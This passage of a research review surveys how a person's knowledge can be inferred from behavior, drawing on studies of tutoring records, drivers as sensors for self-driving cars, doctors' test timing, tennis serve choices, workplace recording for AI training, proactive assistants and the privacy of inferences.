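A misconception can also produce the right answer. *The Correct Answer Trap* (Imran and Bulathwela, 2026) describes a student who works out (−8) − (−5) by subtracting 5 from 8 and adding a minus sign "since there are negatives". This gives the correct answer, −3, but the same method also gives −3 for (−5) − (−8), which is 3. Human annotators found such hidden misconceptions in 1.6 percent of 20,964 answers with short written explanations on Eedi.

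The best of three models, Gemma 4 26B, detected 84 percent of the hidden misconceptions in a test set, but it also flagged 18 percent of the students whose reasoning was sound. Because hidden misconceptions are rare, it raised about eight false alarms for each real case. Imran and Bulathwela propose following each flag with another question, which would be a minor inconvenience for a student with sound reasoning. They have not yet tried this with students. Their data cover only 15 questions, and two of those account for 71 percent of the hidden misconceptions.

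Most school records contain only final answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Acquisition Dynamics in Large Language Models*, trained three small language models to reproduce common algebra mistakes. The models succeeded only when the training data showed each step of the working, and failed when trained on final answers alone, however many there were. The result suggests that recording students' working would give platforms more information about what students know, though the data were synthetic and the models were trained to reproduce mistakes, not diagnose them.

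Wrong answers may be more useful for diagnosing a whole class. In *What Don't You Understand?*, Parker and Zavala-Cerna (2026) used language models to infer common misconceptions from medical students' wrong choices, the quiz questions and lecture transcripts. Their data covered 3,802 course enrollments. Experts rated the results excellent, which shows that the explanations were plausible, but testing whether the students held those misconceptions would require asking them more questions.

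### When an answer is weak evidence

In Bayesian knowledge tracing, a correct answer is weaker evidence of skill when the guess probability is higher. If a student can copy the answer, this probability may be close to 1. In the worked example, raising it from 0.20 to 0.90 makes a correct answer equally likely with or without the skill, so the estimate should stay at 0.40. A system that still assumes 0.20 would raise the estimate to 0.75.

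Hints and revealed answers cause the same problem, but a platform can record them, while it usually cannot detect a chatbot open in another window. ASSISTments gives no credit for an answer if the student asked for a hint or looked at the solution first, and FoundationalASSIST includes this information.

Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues (2026), in *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, looked for the effects of chatbots in records from ALEKS, an American math platform. They compared word problems, which students can easily paste into a chatbot, with problems that require them to read and manipulate a graph. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 27 percent relative to graph problems.

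The researchers then examined a placement test that students take either under supervision or on their own. They used only questions that the system had assigned at random, so that its choice of questions would not bias the results. Relative to graph problems, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25 percent with supervision and rose by 85 percent without it. If 60 percent of students would otherwise have solved a problem, these changes mean that 53 percent would solve it with supervision and 74 percent without. From the unsupervised records alone, students would seem to be improving at word problems, even though supervised students were getting worse at them.

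Rismanchian and colleagues could not observe AI use directly, and their estimate of a 25 percent fall is imprecise, with a plausible range of 2 to 44 percent. Four of the five researchers also work for the company that owns ALEKS. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation for opposite changes with and without supervision. Students who use AI do not always learn less. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students randomly allowed to use AI scored 7 percentage points higher on a knowledge test immediately afterward. An answer produced with AI is therefore poor evidence of what a student knows, but it does not imply that the student knows little.

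### Checks against later performance and across groups

Most studies of knowledge tracing check predictions against more answers from the same platform. They usually hold out some students at random, so they show how well a model works for new students from the same cohort and period. *Stable and Faithful Explanations for Knowledge Tracing* warns that such tests do not show how well the model will work for next year's students. Their habits may have changed, for example because of the spread of chatbots.

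Later performance is a better check on whether an estimate reflects lasting knowledge. Meng and colleagues cite two 2025 studies that used this check. In one, students with higher Bayesian mastery estimates did better in the following lesson. This supports the estimates, although generally strong students would do well in both lessons whatever the model measured. In the other, a randomized experiment on ALEKS, a stricter mastery standard modestly improved retention. Random assignment rules out the possibility that the stricter standard merely selected stronger students. Neither result shows that a student with an estimate of 0.80 has an 80 percent chance of having the skill. Testing that would require comparing the estimates with scores on a separate, supervised test.

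Accuracy also differs between groups of students. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Enough*, tested four neural models on Eedi records from 118,971 students. The AUC was 1.8 to 2.3 percentage points lower for students from poorer families. The most accurate model had the largest gap, and two standard methods for reducing bias helped only when they also made the predictions worse. The gap between male and female students was negligible on Eedi, but the models predicted women's results less well on data from Britain's Open University. An audit for bias on one platform is therefore a poor guide to bias on another.

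A lower AUC does not show whether a model overestimates or underestimates the group's knowledge. Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, found that Bayesian knowledge tracing can treat groups inequitably when its assumptions about learning are wrong. For example, if a student's true learning probability is 0.05 but the system uses 0.15, a wrong answer in the worked example leaves the estimate at 0.22 instead of 0.12. Such errors add up over many questions and may cause the system to move slower learners on too early.

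## Records of skilled people at work

An observer can often assume that a skilled adult has the relevant knowledge and use the person's behavior to learn about the world, whereas a tutoring system uses a student's answers to find out whether the student knows something. People in Baker and colleagues' second experiment did much the same when they worked out where hidden food carts were. Similarly, a driver stopping at a crosswalk suggests that someone is probably on it, and a doctor repeating a blood test within hours suggests that the patient is probably ill. Researchers can often check such inferences, because a pedestrian's position and a patient's survival are easier to establish than a belief.

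### Drivers as sensors

*People as Sensors* (Afolabi, Driggs-Campbell and colleagues, 2017) considers a self-driving car that cannot see part of a crosswalk because another car is in the way. The other car's driver can see it. The method divides the hidden area into a grid and uses Bayes' rule to update the self-driving car's own sensor estimate for each cell, based on what the other driver does.

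Suppose the chance of a hidden pedestrian is 10 percent, and drivers brake 60 percent of the time when there is one and 5 percent of the time when there isn't (these numbers are invented). If the driver brakes, the chance of a pedestrian rises to 57 percent, and if not, it falls to about 4 percent. On a bend where 30 percent of drivers brake even when there is no pedestrian, braking raises the chance only to 18 percent.

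This calculation uses how often drivers brake when a cell is occupied, but it does not represent what this driver has seen. If the driver fails to notice a pedestrian and keeps going, the calculation lowers the estimated chance that a pedestrian is there, just when the danger is greatest.

To learn the probabilities, Afolabi and colleagues had five people drive a simulator for about an hour each, which produced 1,440 approaches to a crosswalk, half of them with a pedestrian. A program sorted the drivers' behavior into ten typical patterns, based on their distance from the crosswalk and their speed and acceleration over the previous half second. The resulting maps had an average error score of 0.17, compared with 1.09 for a standard method that ignored the driver. But the standard method had no information about the hidden area, so the comparison was weak. The drivers were also told to keep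 a steady speed if possible, which made slowing down an unusually clear sign of a pedestrian.

Afolabi and colleagues then used 346 short clips of real video showing drivers and pedestrians. Without information about the driver, their model assigned equal probability to all hidden positions, which gave the pedestrian's true position a probability of 0.064. The table shows how this probability changed with the driver's behavior.

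| Driver's behavior | Probability given to the true position |
|---|---|
| Stopped | 0.257 |
| Slowing down | 0.080 |
| Speeding up | 0.067 |
| Moving slowly | 0.027 |
| Moving fast | 0.002 |

The estimate was four times better when the car had stopped, but hardly better when it was slowing down. When the driver kept a steady speed, the model shifted probability away from where the pedestrian was. Afolabi and colleagues attribute this partly to a shortage of such examples. The test used only moments when a pedestrian was present, so it doesn't measure how often a car that had stopped for another reason would cause a false alarm.

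A driver moving at a steady speed may be on an open road or in flowing traffic. Itkina, Mun and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors*, allow for this ambiguity by predicting several possible maps of the space ahead instead of one. Their neural network takes one second of a driver's movement and assigns probabilities to 100 patterns of free and occupied space ahead. For one driver moving at a steady speed, it gave an open lane and traffic ahead about the same probability. The system then combines the predictions for all visible drivers with a method that distinguishes conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence.

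Itkina and colleagues tested the system on overhead recordings of traffic at a real intersection without signals, so they knew where the hidden cars were. For comparison, they put the 2017 driver model into the same system. The table shows the percentage of hidden cells that each version labeled correctly.

| Hidden cells | 2017 driver model | 2021 model | 2021 model, best of its three likeliest maps |
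|---|---|---|---|
| Occupied | 83% | 66% | 75% |
| Free | 68% | 72% | 78% |
| All | 68% | 72% | 77% |

Nearly all the hidden cells were free, so the bottom row mostly reflects performance on free cells. The newer model was better overall but missed a third of the occupied cells, while the older one, which leaned toward calling cells occupied, missed a sixth. Overlooking a car is usually worse than waiting for one that isn't there, so the newer model's higher overall accuracy does not make it safer. The last column also overstates how well the models would do on the road, because it scores the best of three maps, and which map was best would not be known while driving.

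In one scene, four drivers had stopped for the same hidden car, and combining observations of all four made the system more confident that the space was occupied. This is reasonable if each driver could see the car, but if three of them had stopped only because the first one did, their stops would have added no evidence.

*Occlusion aware obstacle prediction using people as sensors* (Ranaraja, 2024) applies the idea to robots in crowds. The system treats a pedestrian's sudden turn as a sign of an obstacle hidden from the robot. People also turn when they change their minds, so the system discards predictions that its own sensors contradict and gives more weight to those that several pedestrians' movements support. In simulation, the average error was about 8 centimeters. However, the simulated pedestrians moved by reacting to obstacles, as the method assumes, so real crowds would be harder.

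### What a doctor's order reveals

Doctors notice things about patients that never reach the medical record. Weber and Kohane (2013), in *Extracting Physician Group Intelligence from Electronic Health Records*, looked for traces of this knowledge in how long doctors waited before repeating a test. They took 100,000 of these intervals for each of 97 common tests at two Boston hospitals. For each test, they sorted the intervals by the first result into 20 equal groups and found the median wait in each group.

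The median wait before doctors repeated a white blood cell count ranged from 0.77 to 15.4 days, depending on the first result. It was longest for counts of about 6, well inside the hospitals' normal ranges of 4 to 10 and 4.5 to 11. The wait shortened as counts moved away from 6 in either direction, and doctors consistently repeated the test soon when the count was above 16.

The timing also showed that doctors adjust for age. For babies under a month old, the wait was longest at a count of 16.3, which would be alarming in an adult. For the pregnancy hormone hCG, waits were long in two separate ranges, because which results are reassuring depends on whether the patient is pregnant. Doctors already know all this, so the findings are mainly a check that the method works.

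It is harder to tell what doctors know about a particular patient. At a white cell count of about 6, the median time to a repeat test was 59.1 days for outpatients and 22.9 hours for inpatients. Doctors may have retested inpatients sooner because they knew those patients were sicker, or because hospitals routinely take blood every morning.

Weber and Kohane used entropy to measure how much the first result affected the timing:

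H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here *p* is the share of the 20 groups whose median wait falls in a given time period, such as "about a day" or "about a week". Albumin, a blood protein, scored 3.14, one of the two highest scores. Troponin T, a marker of heart damage, scored 0 because the median wait was about half a day whatever the result. Weber and Kohane suggest that a hospital protocol explains this. If so, a repeated troponin test shows that the doctor followed the protocol, but not what the doctor thought.

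A later study, *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018), examined 272 tests and all 669,452 patients treated at two Boston hospitals over one year. For 233 of the tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with survival, regardless of the result. The study also compared predictions of three-year survival based on test results with predictions based on timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and how often doctors had ordered the test. Timing was the better predictor for 118 of 174 tests, or 68 percent.

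A blood test at three in the morning usually means that someone thought it was urgent, and a normal result doesn't show that the patient is as healthy as someone at a routine checkup. But the hour also separates emergency patients from people with appointments, so the time of a test predicts health partly because of where the patient was, not only because of a doctor's judgment.

Even the amount of data in a patient's record can indicate how sick the patient is. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, studied 10,000 patients who had received anesthesia. Patients classed as having severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on about five times as many days as healthy patients. Researchers who select patients with plenty of data will therefore select sicker ones.

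### When a model learns the doctor's suspicion

A model trained on such records can predict illness accurately by detecting that a doctor is worried. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 5 percent of patients have a dangerous infection, and that doctors repeat a blood test within a day for 80 percent of these patients and 10 percent of the others. Seeing a quick repeat then raises the estimated probability of infection from 5 to about 30 percent. This estimate might help a nurse on the next shift who hasn't spoken to the doctor. The doctor learns nothing new from it, because the doctor's own suspicion led to the repeat. A doctor who took the 30 percent as an independent second opinion would count the same suspicion twice.

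Suppose the hospital starts repeating the test every morning for everyone. A quick repeat is no longer evidence of infection, so the probability of infection should stay at 5 percent. A model that still uses the old figures will give every patient a 30 percent chance. The model fails because the doctors' habits have changed, even though the patients are no sicker and the tests are just as accurate.

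Weber and Kohane regard changing practice as an advantage of their method, because the intervals will reflect new medical knowledge without a committee having to write it down. This is true if someone keeps recalculating the intervals. Weber and Kohane also assume that doctors as a group are well informed, so a widespread mistake would look like expertise.

Removing the doctor's influence is difficult. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (2026) acknowledges that doctors often order tests because they already suspect something. Its system fills in missing test results before making a prediction, but the prediction model can still partly detect which tests doctors ordered. The study therefore measures how much the pattern of ordered tests contributes to the predictions. A stricter check would be whether a model still works for patients whose tests followed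 a fixed schedule.

### What tennis servers believe about their chances

A tennis player's beliefs are easier to infer from choices than a doctor's, because the player's goal is clearer. A doctor may order a test out of concern, habit or fear of a lawsuit. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) assumes that a server values winning the service game at 1 and losing it at 0. The server can aim to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. The best choice depends on how likely each serve is to land in, and how likely the server is to win the rally if it does.

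Anderson and colleagues estimated these chances in two ways, using point-by-point records of professional matches. The first estimate used only the outcomes of serves in each direction. The second also had to fit the server's choices, assuming that servers pick the direction they think is best, apart from small random errors. The researchers interpret the second estimate as the server's beliefs, so any difference between the two estimates suggests that the server is mistaken.

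Suppose a player serves left and right equally often but wins 70 percent of points on the left and 60 percent on the right. Players vary their serves so that the receiver can't prepare for one direction. But a player who knew these figures would serve left more often, at least until the receiver adjusted and the advantage disappeared. An even split therefore suggests that the player thinks both serves work equally well.

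Top tennis players appeared to miss many chances to win more service games by choosing better serve directions. Rafael Nadal won 71 percent of his service games against Novak Djokovic, and Anderson and colleagues calculated that he could have won about 91 percent by always choosing the best direction, if Djokovic had not adapted. They estimated gains for 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface, and rejected the hypothesis of optimal play in every one.

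The inferred beliefs depend heavily on how far ahead the server plans. The table compares the share of service games that players won with the share they would expect to win given their inferred beliefs.

| Server and receiver | Games really won | Expected, if planning for the point | Expected, if planning for the whole game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Federer | 79% | 81% | 64% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 72% | 58% |
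| Agassi to Sampras | 87% | 85% | 72% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 85% | 80% |

If Nadal planned for the whole game, his choices would imply that he greatly underestimated himself, an error that someone with his experience would probably have noticed. If he thought only about the current point, his beliefs would be nearly right overall, though still wrong about particular serves. Among ten pairings of elite players, planning for the point fit best in four, planning for the single serve in three and planning for the whole game in one. In the other two, a model with no assumptions about planning fit best. So even when the goal is known, an observer must make assumptions about how people plan, as Armstrong and Mindermann argued.

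Anderson and colleagues conclude that false beliefs, more than poor planning, explain the missed opportunities. Their method favors this conclusion, because a server who knows the true chances but serves out of habit would appear to have false beliefs. They acknowledge that they cannot observe private information, such as a player's health that day. Earlier studies, including one of nearly 500,000 serves, found that players win equally often in each direction, as they should if they choose well. Anderson and colleagues say their result differs largely because they account for the directions of a player's previous serves. The best test would be to ask players to estimate their chances before a match, or to have them try the recommended serves.

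### Recording workers to train AI

Tacit knowledge is knowledge that people use but can't fully put into words, such as a driver's sense that a pedestrian is about to step into the road. Because experts can't write all of it down, companies that want AI systems to do skilled work have an incentive to record people doing that work.

In April 2026, Meta announced a tool that would log its employees' keystrokes and mouse clicks to train AI models, as Toohey (2026) reports in *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt*. The company argued that AI agents need "real examples of how people actually use" computers. More than 1,500 people signed a workers' petition against the program. In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption, although Hale (2026), in *We have heard your concerns*, doubted that the company would grant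 every request.

Later that month, Meta decided to pause the program while it investigated security concerns, according to *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech used to track employees* (Fadilpašić, 2026). Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reported in September that Meta had suspended it after protests and an internal leak that exposed the collected data across the company. The episode shows that a leading AI company valued such recordings enough to risk a conflict with its staff, but it is not evidence that a model can learn tacit knowledge from them.

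The simplest way to use such recordings is imitation learning, in which a model learns what people do in each situation. Rawat and Rust explain that this doesn't require assuming the actions are the best ones. A model that copied Nadal's serves perfectly would also copy his mistakes. Imitation may be enough for teaching an agent to use menus and fill in forms, but a copy of someone's actions can lack the information that guided them. If a model learns from a driver's pedal movements without seeing the road, it may learn how often the driver brakes, but not that the driver brakes for pedestrians.

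A system that infers what lies behind people's actions can do more than copy them. Rawat and Rust describe a model that used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Recommendations based on these preferences improved a measure of route quality by 16 to 24 percent. This is a large practical success at inferring preferences, but it does not show that a system can infer travelers' knowledge.

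Tacit knowledge would be hard to recover from keystrokes alone. Two bookkeepers might approve the same hundred invoices, one checking each supplier's bank details from memory and the other approving anything with the right total. Their keystrokes may be identical, so a model trained only on keystrokes can't tell which bookkeeper knows how to spot a fraud. An employer could find out by adding a test invoice with the wrong bank details and seeing who questions it.

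## Trials of assistants that act on inferred knowledge

An AI assistant that suspects that a bookkeeper has overlooked incorrect bank details must still decide whether to interrupt her. Interrupting wastes her time if she has already noticed the error, but if she hasn't, the fraud goes through unless the assistant speaks up. The benchmarks described earlier mostly don't test this decision, because the user is mistaken in every *BASIS* scenario and the person MindZero helps always has a task to share. Trials of assistants can test it, but many use simulated people whose needs were written by the researchers.

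### When an interruption pays

Suppose that help saves someone 30 seconds if they need it, and that an unneeded interruption costs them 10. If *p* is the probability that they need help, speaking up gains 30 × *p* seconds on average and loses 10 × (1 − *p*). It pays when:

p > 10 / (30 + 10) = 0.25

In general, the threshold is the harm of an unneeded interruption divided by the sum of that harm and the benefit of needed help. Designers have long weighed the two, and *Must AI Spell It Out?* (Das, Demberg and Feit, 2026) traces the idea to a 1999 paper by Eric Horvitz. At a threshold of 25 percent, an assistant can be wrong three times out of four and still break even. For a surgeon who would lose 90 seconds to an unneeded interruption, the threshold is 75 percent.

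The calculation works only if the assistant's probabilities are right. Suppose it estimates a 40 percent chance of need in situations where people really need help 20 percent of the time. It expects each interruption to save 6 seconds on average, but each one actually wastes 2. If it instead estimates 5 percent when the truth is 30 percent, it stays silent and gives up an average saving of 2 seconds each time. AUC does not detect such errors, because it depends only on how a system ranks people. Doubling every estimate would leave the AUC unchanged but cause many more interruptions.

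The assistant may also give the wrong help. If its help solves the problem only 40 percent of the time and otherwise wastes 10 seconds, helping someone who needs it saves 0.4 × 30 − 0.6 × 10 = 6 seconds on average. The threshold then rises from 25 percent to 10 / 16, or about 63 percent.

### Simulated people

*MindHelper* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a robot in a simulated home can tell when to help. In one episode, David is wrong about where an apple is. The robot does nothing as long as his mistake doesn't matter to him. When he looks for the apple and can't find it, the robot takes it out of the refrigerator and gives it to him.

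The MindClaw system keeps one list of where things are and another of where each person thinks those things are. After each observation, it chooses whether to update the lists, reason about the person, act or do nothing. It acts only when the lists differ and the person's false belief blocks what they are trying to do.

| System | Intervened in time when needed | Stayed silent when not needed | Completed the task |
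|---|---|---|---|
| MindClaw | 35.7% | 99.9% | 14.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.6% | 99.5% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 12.1% | 94.3% | 0% |
| OneThinker | 0% | 100% | 0% |

OneThinker, a model for reasoning about video, scored perfectly on staying silent because it never intervened. MindClaw did better than the other systems but still missed almost two thirds of the cases where someone needed help, and it usually failed to complete the task. The comparison somewhat favors MindClaw, because Zhang, Wan and colleagues derived its rules from earlier successes and failures in the same kind of episode, while the other models had only instructions.

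With its list of people's beliefs removed, MindClaw completed no tasks. This suggests that it needed to track beliefs to succeed, although the rest of the system had been designed to rely on that list.

Waiting until a false belief gets in the way avoids needless corrections, but by then David has already wasted time searching. The rule would be dangerous for someone who wrongly believes the stove is off, since that belief might not get in their way until there is a fire.

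People also make mistakes because they forget. In *More Than Irrational*, Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025) modeled a user who plans well but has an unreliable memory. The simulated user looks at an object in one room, then must walk to the end of a corridor and turn toward the matching object. At every step, each memory of the object disappears with probability θ. If θ is 0.4, the memory from a single look has a 22 percent chance of lasting three steps.

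The simulated users account for their own forgetfulness when they plan. When θ is 0.4, the user looks at the object several times before leaving. At 0.7, it forgets on the way and goes back to check. At 1, it turns at random without looking. An observer who assumed the user had perfect memory would find all three behaviors irrational.

The assistant uses a weighted sample of hypotheses to infer θ and the user's current memories from the user's movements, much as Sequential Inverse Plan Search infers goals. At first, values of θ such as 0.4 and 0.6 can be hard to distinguish because they lead to similar behavior, but after 45 steps the average error had fallen by 90 percent.

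The assistant can then do nothing, remind the user of what it saw for a small cost, or recommend a move for a higher cost. Zhu and colleagues trained it to balance these costs against the user's success:

- It rarely intervened for users with θ of 0.3 or less.
- Between 0.4 and 0.8, it gave many more reminders and recommendations, often just before the final turn.
- At 0.9 and above, it relied more on recommendations, because the user would probably forget a reminder immediately.

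This is a sensible way to adapt, but the assistant had major advantages. It knew the map, the goal's location and how forgetting works, so it only had to estimate how fast this user forgets. The simulated user also believed every reminder and followed a recommendation whenever it was unsure enough. Real people may distrust a reminder that contradicts what they remember, and they forget in more complicated ways.

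Simulations of people can also be wrong about when real people welcome an interruption. *Design and Evaluation of Generative Agent-based Platform for Human-Assistant Interaction Research* (2025) used simulated residents to repeat a week-long field study of smart speakers. The simulated residents decided whether to accept invitations to talk. They accepted extremely often while sleeping or washing, so an assistant tuned on their responses would wake people up. They accepted much less often than the real participants while resting, doing chores or just arriving home. The simulation was more accurate for activities that require concentration, such as studying.

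### Alerts fitted to what people knew

Das and colleagues ran a trial with real people in which the assistant knew what the participants had been told. Each of the 114 participants watched 24 changing numbers on a screen, which described the battery, altitude and other properties of four drones. Each scene lasted about 17 seconds, and participants had to click on three or four numbers as they became critical. A briefing beforehand warned them about either 75 or 30 percent of these problems.

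A voice assistant helped participants but did not have time to announce every problem. For 56 participants, it described each problem in full, in order of appearance, until its speaking time ran out. For the other 58, it used a planner that took account of their briefing. If they already expected trouble with drone 3's battery, the assistant could just say "battery low".

The planner simulates how a listener will interpret each possible alert. In a simple version of the method, an alert's score is:

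score = ln L(problem | alert) − cost of the alert

L is the probability that the listener will identify the right problem. The short alerts lasted about 1.7 seconds on average and the full ones 2.8. If each second lowers the score by 0.1, the short alert "battery low" scores −0.05 − 0.17 = −0.22 for a well-briefed listener with a 95 percent chance of interpreting it correctly, which beats −0.28 for the full alert. For a listener with only a 50 percent chance of understanding it, the short alert scores −0.86, so the planner should name the drone.

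| | Planner | Full alerts in order |
|---|---|---|
| Problems caught, all scenes | 85.8% | 78.5% |
| Problems caught after a detailed briefing | 85.7% | 82.4% |
| Problems caught after a limited briefing | 86.0% | 74.5% |
| Problems announced that were not in the briefing | 94.1% | 38.3% |
| Late problems announced | 83.2% | 0% |
| Late problems caught | 89.5% | 47.3% |

The planner helped most when participants knew least, and the difference it made after a detailed briefing was not statistically significant. Participants also understood the short alerts well. Their first click was correct 93 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for someone who relied on the words alone. They took about 0.6 seconds longer to interpret a short alert, but they still responded sooner because the alert itself was more than a second shorter.

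After each scene, participants marked which of the 24 numbers they thought had become critical. The planner made no clear overall difference to how well they did this, although its users had just caught more problems. One participant said that each problem "was forgotten as the next came up". Das and colleagues could not tell whether people had formed beliefs and then forgotten them, or had acted on each alert without forming an overall understanding of the scene.

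Such questions are therefore an uncertain reference standard, as in the driving-simulator tests described earlier. For an assistant, it matters in practice whether the person has to remember the information. A drone operator in the middle of a shift may only need to catch a problem in time, but one who has to brief the next operator also needs to remember it.

The experiment is good evidence that help works better when it fits what people know, but it does not show that an assistant can infer this knowledge. The planner's information was accurate because the experimenters had written the briefings. An assistant that wrongly assumed a person knew about drone 3 might give an alert that the person couldn't understand. The planner also chose different problems to announce and saved time for late ones, so shorter wording explains only part of the improvement.

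### Help timed to signs of difficulty

In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026), 32 participants answered factual questions, such as how a turbocharger works, while the system measured their skin conductance and mouse movements. A classifier adapted to each person predicted from these signals when they needed help, and a language model then offered an explanation.

Every participant also used two comparison versions, one that adjusted its timing in the wrong direction and one that adjusted it at random. The well-timed version raised the share of correct answers from 41 to 62 percent and reduced the share of missed needs from 50.9 to 22.9 percent. All three versions offered assistance, so the experiment comes close to isolating the effect of good timing.

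The difference from an ordinary assistant would probably be smaller, since few designers would deliberately adjust the timing in the wrong direction. An assistant can also miss fewer needs by offering help more often. The reference standard was whether people said they had needed help, and someone who confidently picks a wrong answer may say no. Skin conductance has a similar weakness, because a person with a false belief may feel no strain, so the system detects difficulty more directly than ignorance.

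Waiting for people to ask isn't a good alternative in surveys, where often fewer than 10 percent use optional explanations, according to earlier research that Liu, Karoui and colleagues cite. Waiting for people to stop working isn't a good alternative either, because a pause may mean that they are planning, reading or coordinating with a colleague (*Precision Proactivity*, 2025).

Changes in the work itself may be a better sign. *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025) examined 398 unprompted offers of help from a programming assistant. Programmers engaged with 53 percent of them, ignored or didn't notice 35 percent, and found 12 percent disruptive. They engaged most often after changing several lines at once (73 percent), writing a comment (69 percent) or running the program (67 percent).

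If each offer a programmer engaged with saved 30 seconds and every other offer wasted 10, these interruptions would save about 11 seconds each on average. But merely replying to the assistant counted as engagement, so the true saving may be much smaller. The assistant also misread some signals because programmers used them differently. For example, one person might select code to ask about it, while another might select it just to keep their place.

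### Assistants that watch screens and surroundings

Coco, an assistant that monitors a user's screen, learns such differences from the user's reactions. In *Deep Personalization*, Shao, Bian and colleagues (2026) had 10 people use Coco for a week of ordinary computer work. Its screen observations, which raise privacy concerns, stayed on the users' devices. When Coco predicts that it can help, it shows a short invitation, and the user has to click to see the full suggestion.

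A thumbs-up counted as a correct offer. A thumbs-down, or closing the invitation without reading the suggestion, counted as a false trigger. Asking for help while Coco was silent counted as a miss. Over the week, the average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. An F1 of 0.2 corresponds to about eight errors (false triggers or misses) for every correct offer, and an F1 of 0.5 to about two.

The improvement is encouraging, but even at the end of the week Coco made more mistakes than correct offers. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that people may want help without asking for it, so the true number of misses could be higher. The trial had no comparison group, so part of the improvement could have come from changes in how people used Coco. If they stopped asking it for things, for example, the number of recorded misses would fall.

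One of the researchers examined what Coco had learned on their own computer. By the second day, it treated a visible "TODO" as a sign that help was welcome. By the fifth, it offered help when the researcher was filling in the missing text but not when they were scrolling through the document. These rules predict when a person wants help but don't represent what the person knows.

In a separate test with four types of simulated user, the same kind of adaptation raised the F1 score of the model behind Coco from 0.19 to 0.48. The model also interrupted at 25 percent of the moments when the user didn't want help, up from 5 percent. Whether this is an improvement overall depends on how disruptive each interruption is, which F1 doesn't measure.

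Smart glasses let an assistant observe people away from their desks. *ProAgent* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses video, sound, movement and location to offer information such as bus times and price comparisons. Twenty people recorded parts of their daily lives with the glasses and later rated the help that the system generated from the recordings. More than 85 percent thought the timing was appropriate, 75 percent found the content useful, and 85 percent were willing to use the system.

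Reviewing a suggestion afterward is different from being interrupted by it in a shop, so these ratings probably understate the annoyance. The system also misjudged what people cared about, comparing prices for cheap everyday items and giving bus times at stops the wearer didn't use. Participants had marked in advance when they would want help, but some later approved of reminders at moments they had not marked. The same offer could therefore count as a false trigger according to the advance marks and a success according to the later reviews.

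Yang and colleagues' system also checks whether the wearer is paying attention to something before offering help with it. Some of the simpler systems in their comparison gave information about subway advertisements while the wearer was looking at a phone. Removing the safeguards that control delivery, including this check, nearly doubled the number of reminders but hardly changed the F1 score.

A person's goal is easier to predict when they are following a recipe. *Pro²Assist* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used smart glasses to track which step of a task the wearer had reached and display instructions at the right time. On recordings from public datasets, the system identified the step correctly 94 percent of the time, and its rates of false and missed triggers were each below 8 percent. In a study of 20 people, 18 found it useful and 4 found its messages somewhat long or excessive.

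Most of the people who complained had done the task before. One said the instructions still felt "intrusive to read through each time". The system had correctly inferred what they were doing but not that they already knew how. For these users, estimating their skill could have improved the help more than tracking the steps better.

Actions can also be ambiguous while they are still in progress. When one participant reached for the cinnamon, the system inferred that the participant wanted the banana slices next to it, and corrected itself only after the participant picked up the cinnamon. The system told another participant to move on while they were still scooping peanut butter. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes a similar problem in a system called Satori, which can lose track of the step and repeatedly ask for confirmation if it misses a hand movement.

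The same survey describes an assistant that comes closer to estimating knowledge. It models what the wearer is holding in memory, based on what they have recently seen and heard, and uses the model to decide when to speak. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* notes that these memory states are computed estimates, not measurements. Users' approval of the timing wouldn't show that the estimates are right.

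### Tutoring

A tutoring system faces a similar decision when it chooses between another practice question and the next topic. With the traditional cutoff of 95 percent, a student keeps practicing as long as the estimated chance that they haven't mastered the skill is above 5 percent. By the threshold formula, this makes sense if the benefit of a needed question is 19 times the harm of an unneeded one. A cutoff of 80 percent implies that the benefit is only 4 times the harm.

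A randomized experiment within a single product, ALEKS, found that a stricter mastery standard modestly improved retention. But a stricter standard also tends to give students more practice, so the improvement doesn't show that the system's estimates directed practice to the right students. Extra questions for everyone might have worked as well.

Trials that compare students with and without an AI tutor provide even less evidence about the value of estimating knowledge, because they test a whole product. Whatever the quality of its estimates, a tutor could succeed because it explains things clearly, or fail because students copy its answers or rarely open it.

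A more informative trial would give all students the same tutor and the same number of questions. The tutor would choose questions for half the students based on their own answers, and for the other half based on the answers of a randomly chosen classmate. Any difference in scores on a later, supervised test would come from fitting the questions to the student.

Lee and colleagues' simulated students did about as well with a wrong diagnosis as with a correct one. If real students did as well with questions chosen for a classmate as with questions chosen for them, more accurate estimates of their knowledge would help little until the tutor used those estimates better.

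## Privacy: evidence of unwanted inference, and the law

An assistant that can tell when someone needs help may also learn things that person never chose to share. People can reveal a fact without stating it by acting on it, and so can software that acts for them. *InferPriv* (Huang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI assistant that books a work trip for a user with diabetes. The assistant's message never mentions the condition, but it asks for a refrigerator for medical supplies and a low-sugar breakfast, so the travel coordinator can guess that the user has diabetes.

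A wrong guess can do as much damage as a correct one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2 percent of a company's staff are pregnant, and that 90 percent of them and 15 percent of everyone else decline wine at a company dinner. By Bayes' rule, someone who declines has an 11 percent chance of being pregnant. A manager who quietly passes over everyone who declined would be wrong about eight out of nine of them. Those employees couldn't correct the mistake because they wouldn't know about it.

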